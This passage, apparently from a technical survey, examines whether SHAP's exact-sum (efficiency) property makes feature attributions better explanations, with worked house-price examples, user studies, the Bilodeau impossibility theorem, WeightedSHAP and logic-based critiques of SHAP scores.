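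For neural networks, a correct total depends on the software having a suitable rule for every layer. SHAP's *Issues* page from spring 2024 lists a report of attributions that don't sum to a TensorFlow model's output, and another of a PyTorch layer that the software didn't recognise. If the software lacked a rule for the neuron in the earlier example and used the ordinary gradient instead, it would give the features 2 and 1, a total of 3, although the output rises by only 2. Later releases added support for more layers, including PyTorch's Identity layer in version 0.48.0 and its Flatten layer in version 0.49.0.

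A network must also not be in training mode, which changes how dropout and batch normalisation work, according to SHAP's documentation. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the same input can give different outputs.

Rounding normally causes only tiny gaps, but the limits of computer arithmetic can cause larger ones. Version 0.47.1 fixed a check failure caused by overflow in a 32-bit integer, which can't store whole numbers above about 4.3 billion.

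### Intervals for tree attributions

Zhu and colleagues calculate an interval for each SHAP value of a tree, to show how much the value could change if the training data had a few more examples of unknown class. If 20 of the 60 examples in a leaf belong to the target class, the leaf predicts 20/60. With one more example, it would predict 20/61 or 21/61, depending on that example's class. The method spreads a chosen number of extra examples over the leaves and finds the lowest and highest possible attribution for each feature.

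The ends of these intervals generally don't add up to a possible total. In the table of leaves above, suppose the price of a large house with no garden could be anything from 240 to 260. The size's attribution then ranges from 55 to 65 and the garden's from 35 to 45. The lower ends sum to 90 and the upper ends to 110, but the total is always 100, because raising that price increases the size's attribution and reduces the garden's by the same amount.

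Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing the separate intervals of two attributions, because the endpoints may come from different leaf values. For rankings, they suggest finding the range of the difference between the two attributions when both use the same leaf values.

Their experiments use a simpler and stricter test that ranks one feature above another only if their intervals don't overlap. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, with two extra examples, attribution sizes were 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so either could rank higher, but both rank above age.

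### Models with random outputs

A language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This means f(x) has no single value for the attributions to add up to until we decide what to explain. An April 2024 question on SHAP's issues page about using the library with GPT-4 through its API is labeled "wontfix", so users may have to make this decision themselves.

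If we can read the model's probabilities, we can explain the probability of one answer. For a fixed prompt and settings, that probability is a fixed number, so everything proved for other models applies. If we can see only the text, we can score each answer and explain the average score. Efficiency then holds for the true averages, but we have to estimate those from repeated runs.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with the full prompt and 30% of the time when we hide two of its sentences. The two sentences' attributions should sum to 0.5. If we run each version ten times, the model might answer correctly 7 times with the full prompt and 4 times with the sentences hidden, which gives an estimated sum of 0.3. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.19 with ten runs of each version and 0.02 with a thousand.

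Reusing the same estimates keeps the sum exact. Suppose the score is 0.4 with neither sentence shown, 0.6 with only the first, and 0.7 with both. The first sentence adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the second adds 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, for a total of 0.3. If we run the version with only the first sentence again before adding the second, and this time get 0.4, the second sentence seems to add 0.3 and the total becomes 0.5. This matches the true total only because of random error. We should therefore store one estimate for each coalition and report the number of runs behind it.

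## Whether an exact sum makes a better explanation

An exact sum is worth having only if it helps someone understand or use a prediction. There are four main reasons to think it does: the attributions leave none of the deviation unexplained, they are in the units of the output, we can add them up and compare them between cases, and a reader can check that they sum to the deviation.

### What the sum offers

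If a house's price is 65 above average, efficiency guarantees that the attributions sum to 65. This rules out results like the two zeros for "1 OR 1". Albini and colleagues argue that this property is what makes a set of scores a true attribution. But attributions with an exact sum can still be a poor explanation. They leave the base value of 245 unexplained and can hide joint effects, and giving all 65 to the station would also produce the correct sum.

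Attributions in thousands are easier to understand than abstract scores, but the units come from the marginal contributions, which are differences between prices, rather than from efficiency. The leave-one-out scores of 40, 30 and 5 are therefore in thousands too. Efficiency adds a fixed scale, so that we can call the size's 35 a part of the 65. This works well only when the attributions have the same sign. For a large house near a station but without a garden, they are 25, −25 and 5, which sum to 5, so the size would account for 500% of the total.

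We can also add attributions over groups of features. For our house, the building and its plot together get 60 and the location gets 5. With interactions among three or more features, though, a group's total depends on how finely we divided the features. Suppose three features add 12 only when all three are known. Each gets 4, so the first two together get 8. But if we treat those two as a single feature, that feature gets 6.

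A similar problem arises when we compare two cases by subtracting their attributions. Our house costs 60 more than the one without a garden. The attributions differ by 10 for size, 50 for the garden and 0 for the station, which correctly sum to 60. But both houses are large, so size can't explain any of the difference. If we instead explain the difference directly, using the second house as the reference, the garden gets the whole 60.

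The most common summary of many predictions, the mean absolute SHAP value, doesn't preserve the exact sum. Over the eight kinds of house, the mean absolute values are 30 for the size, 20 for the garden and 5 for the station, a total of 55, but the prices differ from their average by only 31.25 on average. The total is larger because attributions with opposite signs partly cancel within a prediction, while their absolute values don't. If we average the signed attributions instead, every feature gets zero. A bar chart of mean absolute values can still rank the features, but its bars don't divide up any prediction or deviation.

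*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes the waterfall plot, the chart that depends most directly on efficiency. The first bar starts at the average prediction and each later bar starts where the previous one ended, so the last bar ends at the prediction. For our house, the bars run from 245 to 280, then to 305, then to 310. A reader can check this arithmetic and notice a missing bar, but can't tell whether 35 and 25 are the right amounts. The plot also needs a single output, because with several classes each bar would have to represent several numbers.

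### What people do with the explanations

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Shapley explanations help people make decisions. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. They saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds, which differed in how they filled in unknown features. The software forced all eight kinds to sum exactly to the prediction minus the base value.

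No kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the kind, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the highest one runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Several kinds did raise confidence. Conditional values multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, and a baseline of feature means multiplied them by 1.49. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but for a uniform background the factor was only 1.02, with a standard error of 0.13.

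Confidence without better accuracy is a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A direct test would be to count how often people followed the model when it was wrong.

The odds ratio for perceived clarity ranged from 0.57 with an all-zero baseline to 1.52 when each unknown feature was drawn separately. Every explanation had an exact sum, so an exact sum isn't enough to make an explanation clear. We can't tell from the study whether it helps, because no participant saw explanations without one.

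*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six types of explanation display, including SHAP's waterfall and force plots, in seven loan scenarios. The contributions lead to the predicted probability in the SHAP plots, but in another display they sum to a score that isn't the probability. Comprehension and trust were inversely related, and since the models were biased, people who understood them had good reason to trust them less. The displays also differed in layout and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sum either.

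A written summary may help people understand a prediction more than an exact sum does. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which people understood least when they saw only the input and the result. A SHAP or LIME chart with a summary written by ChatGPT improved comprehension significantly. LIME doesn't guarantee an exact sum, so this result is little evidence that efficiency makes explanations better.

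In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the EU's data protection law, participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one called them "too difficult for me". Several thought plain text would suit consumers better. Still, they thought the plots could be of some help to customers challenging a decision, by showing them where to inquire further. One remarked that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". For that purpose, a customer needs to know which features mattered but doesn't need to know that their attributions add up.

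The same is true of credit decisions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant has to give the main reasons, which requires a ranking but not a total. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show how unstable such rankings can be. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If a lender retrains the model 20 times with different random seeds, each feature can rank first about half the time. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They argue that developers should disclose this instability under the EU's AI Act.

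SHAP values can sum exactly for each of these retrained models, so efficiency doesn't prevent the problem. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging feature importances over at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. This can leave correlated features tied. They average mean absolute values, so the results no longer add up to a prediction. Averaging the signed attributions would keep the sum, and the total would be the average of the models' predictions. Their importances also describe a whole dataset, whereas a rejection letter concerns one applicant, whose top reason may be more or less stable than the dataset's ranking.

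### One feature

With only one feature, there is nothing to divide. Efficiency alone determines the attribution:

φ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The formula contains the output at x and the average output, but nothing about whether f rises or falls at x.

Suppose a model predicts a house's price from its floor area alone. The background data contains areas of 50, 100 and 150 square metres, all equally likely, and the house whose prediction we want to explain has 100. Here are three possible models.

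| Floor area | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 325 | 295 |
| 100 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 150 | 325 | 100 | 325 |
| Average | 245 | 245 | 310 |
| Attribution at 100 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

If the first two models follow straight lines between these points, a slightly larger house would cost more under Model 1 and less under Model 2, but floor area gets an attribution of 65 in both. An owner planning to extend the house therefore can't tell from the attribution whether the extension would raise the price.

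Model 3 matches Model 1 for houses of 90 square metres or more and differs only for smaller ones. Small changes in floor area around 100 square metres therefore have the same effect in both models, yet floor area's attribution is 65 in one and 0 in the other. So an attribution of zero doesn't show that the predicted price is insensitive to floor area.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this problem to models with many features. Its theorem applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X)] for every model, input and background, which is the efficiency property of SHAP.

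Their linearity condition concerns additive models. If f(x) = f_1(x_1) + ... + f_n(x_n), feature j must get the attribution it would get if f_j were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that attribution:

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP satisfy both conditions. Conditional SHAP generally isn't linear in this sense when features are dependent. For the earlier model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), it gives attributions of 1 + α and 3 − α, but linearity requires 1 and 3. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover conditional SHAP with dependent features, although the one-feature example still applies.

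Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user considers two possible behaviours of the model near x, for example that the price rises with floor area (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). A test takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality:

- specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the null hypothesis over all models for which it is true;
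- sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it over all models for which the alternative is true.

A user who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem states that no test based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some distance δ of its current value, and the background must include values outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition, but linear models don't.

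The proof builds two models that behave differently near x but have the same attributions. Both depend only on feature j. One rises near x_j and the other falls, and each is piecewise linear further away, with the pieces chosen so that its average output is f(x) − φ. By completeness and linearity, feature j gets an attribution of φ in both models and every other feature gets zero. If a test rejects with probability p given these attributions, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p.

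#### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. The first is algorithmic recourse, where someone wants to know whether to increase or decrease a feature to get a better outcome. Formally, this means comparing the model's average output just above x_j with its average just below. The second is identifying a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The user has to distinguish a model that doesn't respond to small changes in the feature from one whose output changes by at least ε. For both tasks, no test based on complete and linear attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

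The ordinary gradient, by contrast, can always detect whether a differentiable model is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. The gradient also satisfies the linearity condition, so the crucial difference is completeness, which makes the attributions depend on the model's behaviour on a background that may be far from the input.

These are worst-case results. They show that attributions alone can't guarantee a correct answer, not that they are wrong half of the time for models that people actually train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average over a family of simple models, ax² − x being one case, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. The slope there is 2a − 1, and the attribution is

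a(1 − E[X²]) − (1 − E[X])

If the background has E[X] = 0 and E[X²] = 0.6, the slope is positive when a > 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a > 2.5. Their signs disagree for about 30% of the models.

Their proposition states that the signs disagree more than a quarter of the time whenever E[X²] is between 1/2 and 1. This holds only under a further condition, such as a background mean of zero. With a single reference at 0.8, E[X²] is 0.64 and the attribution is positive when a > 0.56, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models. A reference close to the input makes the attribution a much better guide to local behaviour.

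Later papers sometimes misreport the main theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that it shows no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and the theorem is about what a user can't infer from them.

### The eight datasets

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the two tasks on networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The networks were small by current standards, and their average test accuracies on the classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

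For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature increased or when it decreased, then tried to predict this from the attribution's sign and size. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases, then tried to predict this from the attribution's size alone.

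They tried 40 thresholds for each test and plotted the true positives against the false positives. SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to the line for random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular tasks, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

This is good evidence that the problem the theorem describes occurs in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of completeness. The methods also differ in how far from the input they evaluate the model, and the methods that lack completeness failed on images too. The SHAP values for tabular data were estimated from 100 background rows and 500 sampled coalitions, so sampling error may also have contributed.

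### Asking about a difference from a reference

The natural reply is that SHAP is meant for a different question. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) distinguishes explaining a prediction relative to a background from explaining a transition to a counterfactual input. In the floor-area example, 65 is the correct figure for how far the price is above average. It is correct for both Model 1 and Model 2, although their predictions would respond differently to an extension.

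This reply justifies the number but not the way many people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. Model 3 shows why that inference can fail.

It is better to choose a reference that matches the question. If the owner wants to extend the house to 150 square metres, we can use a house of that size as the reference. The attribution for the current floor area is then 310 − 325 = −15 under Model 1 and 310 − 100 = 210 under Model 2, so the extension would raise the predicted price by 15 under Model 1 and lower it by 210 under Model 2. Here efficiency makes the attribution exactly the right answer to the owner's question. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a background that lies partly outside the range we are asking about.

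Albini and colleagues took this approach in an earlier method, Counterfactual SHAP, which uses counterfactuals of the input as the background. They report that it is better than ordinary SHAP at identifying the features that would change a decision.

For a single proposed change, however, we could run the model on the new input. Attributions are useful only when several features change together and we want to divide the effect among them. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly, because with enough evaluations near x, a user can answer any question about its local behaviour. In their example, the user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, the user can detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, using about 20,000 evaluations. The number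 of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so direct querying works only for narrow questions.

### Giving up the sum for a better ranking

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, observe that many users only want to know which features matter most. They therefore consider efficiency inessential, since multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number changes their sum but not their order.

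WeightedSHAP averages a feature's marginal contributions separately for each position in the joining order. For the size of our house, the averages are 30 when it joins first, 35 when it joins second and 40 when it joins last. SHAP gives each position a weight of 1/3, while WeightedSHAP uses the weights that score best on a measure the user selects. If all the weight goes to the last position, the result is leave-one-out, whose total for the house is 75.

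Kwon and Zou choose the weights to minimise the prediction recovery error. To compute this error, they reveal the features one at a time in order of importance, record after each step how far the expected output is from the prediction, and add up the distances. With SHAP's order for our house, the expected price is 275, 305 and then 310 after the three steps, so the error is 35 + 5 + 0 = 40.

In a simulation with a linear model and 100 correlated features, WeightedSHAP had an average error of 0.77, compared with 1.65 for SHAP and 1.49 when all the weight went to the last position. Weighting only the last position also made the attributions hard to estimate, and WeightedSHAP was a compromise between that and SHAP's equal weights. Its advantage over SHAP isn't surprising, because its weights were chosen to minimise this error and equal weights were among the options.

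The tests against the true outcomes are more informative. On a dataset about aircraft wings, WeightedSHAP's top ten features gave a mean squared error of 0.53, lower than SHAP's order gave with any number of features. On fraud data, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995, again better than SHAP's order with any number. (AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, and 1 is perfect.) Both orders must give the same result once all the features are known, so in each case WeightedSHAP's selection also did better than the complete set.

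Recovery error is a questionable measure of importance. Suppose the average output is 0 and the prediction is 10. Knowing only the first feature raises the expected output to 25, and knowing only the second leaves it at 0. SHAP gives them 17.5 and −7.5. The second feature ranks higher by recovery error because 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is, even though we learn nothing new about the output from that feature alone. With two features, SHAP's ranking disagrees with this measure only when the expected output given SHAP's top feature overshoots the prediction, as it does here. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure for evaluating attributions.

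The rescaling argument also works in reverse. If WeightedSHAP's attributions have a positive total and the prediction is above average, we can multiply them all by one positive factor to restore the exact sum without changing the ranking. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't prevent a better ranking. It forces equal weights only when combined with Shapley's other axioms. Rescaling satisfies efficiency but breaks additivity, as it does for Banzhaf values.

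### Scores that mislead about relevance

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé criticise SHAP using formal logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values keeps the output close enough to the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

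Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) give an example in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* of a small regression tree with two binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The input is (1, 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ stays at 1, the output stays at 1, so the first feature is sufficient by itself and the second is irrelevant. Yet the first feature gets a SHAP value of 0 and the second gets 1/4, which suggests the opposite. The average output is 3/4. Learning x₁ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if it comes second, so its effects cancel. The two SHAP values still sum to 1/4, which is exactly the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 3/4.

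The paper counts outputs within 0.5 of the prediction as close enough, but the example works only with a slightly smaller limit. Changing x₁ alone moves the output from 1 to 3/2, a difference of exactly 0.5, so under the printed limit the second feature would also be sufficient by itself and therefore relevant.

The same three researchers showed in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) that outputs of 1 − 6α, 1 + 2α, 1 and 1 give SHAP values of 0 and α, so the irrelevant feature's attribution can be as large as we like. They also proved that similar problems occur for Boolean classifiers with any number of features and for smooth regression models. Using a single reference input doesn't solve the problem. With (0, 0) as the reference and outputs of 0, 2, 1 and 1, the values are 0 and 1.

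These values correctly measure how learning the features changes the expected output, which is what SHAP is defined to measure. If we don't know x₁, learning that x₂ is 1 rules out the output of −1/2 and raises the expected output. But the values would badly mislead someone who wants to change the prediction, because only x₁ affects it when changed alone.

#### A repair that keeps the Shapley sum

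Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, not to Shapley values. They keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0. With this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

Efficiency still holds, but for a different total. The full set of features is always sufficient, and the empty set is not unless the output barely varies. Except in that case, the scores sum to 1 however far the prediction is from the average, so we can no longer reconstruct f(x) from them. For some logical circuits, ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently, but computing the repaired scores is NP-hard.

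A variant called sSHAP, which requires less computation, replaces the model's output with 1 when it is close enough to the prediction and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two methods on 112 inputs to six small decision trees. SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger attribution than a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, while sSHAP never did. However, they chose trees already known to cause problems, and sSHAP is not guaranteed to avoid this error on other models.

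The repaired scores also depend heavily on the limit. For our house, suppose any price within 20 of 310 counts as close enough. Knowing the size and the garden is then sufficient, since the price must be 300 or 310, and no smaller set is sufficient. The scores are 1/2 for the size, 1/2 for the garden and 0 for the station. With a limit of 5, all three features are necessary and each gets 1/3. A buyer would learn which features keep the price near 310, but not that the station contributes only 5 of the 65.
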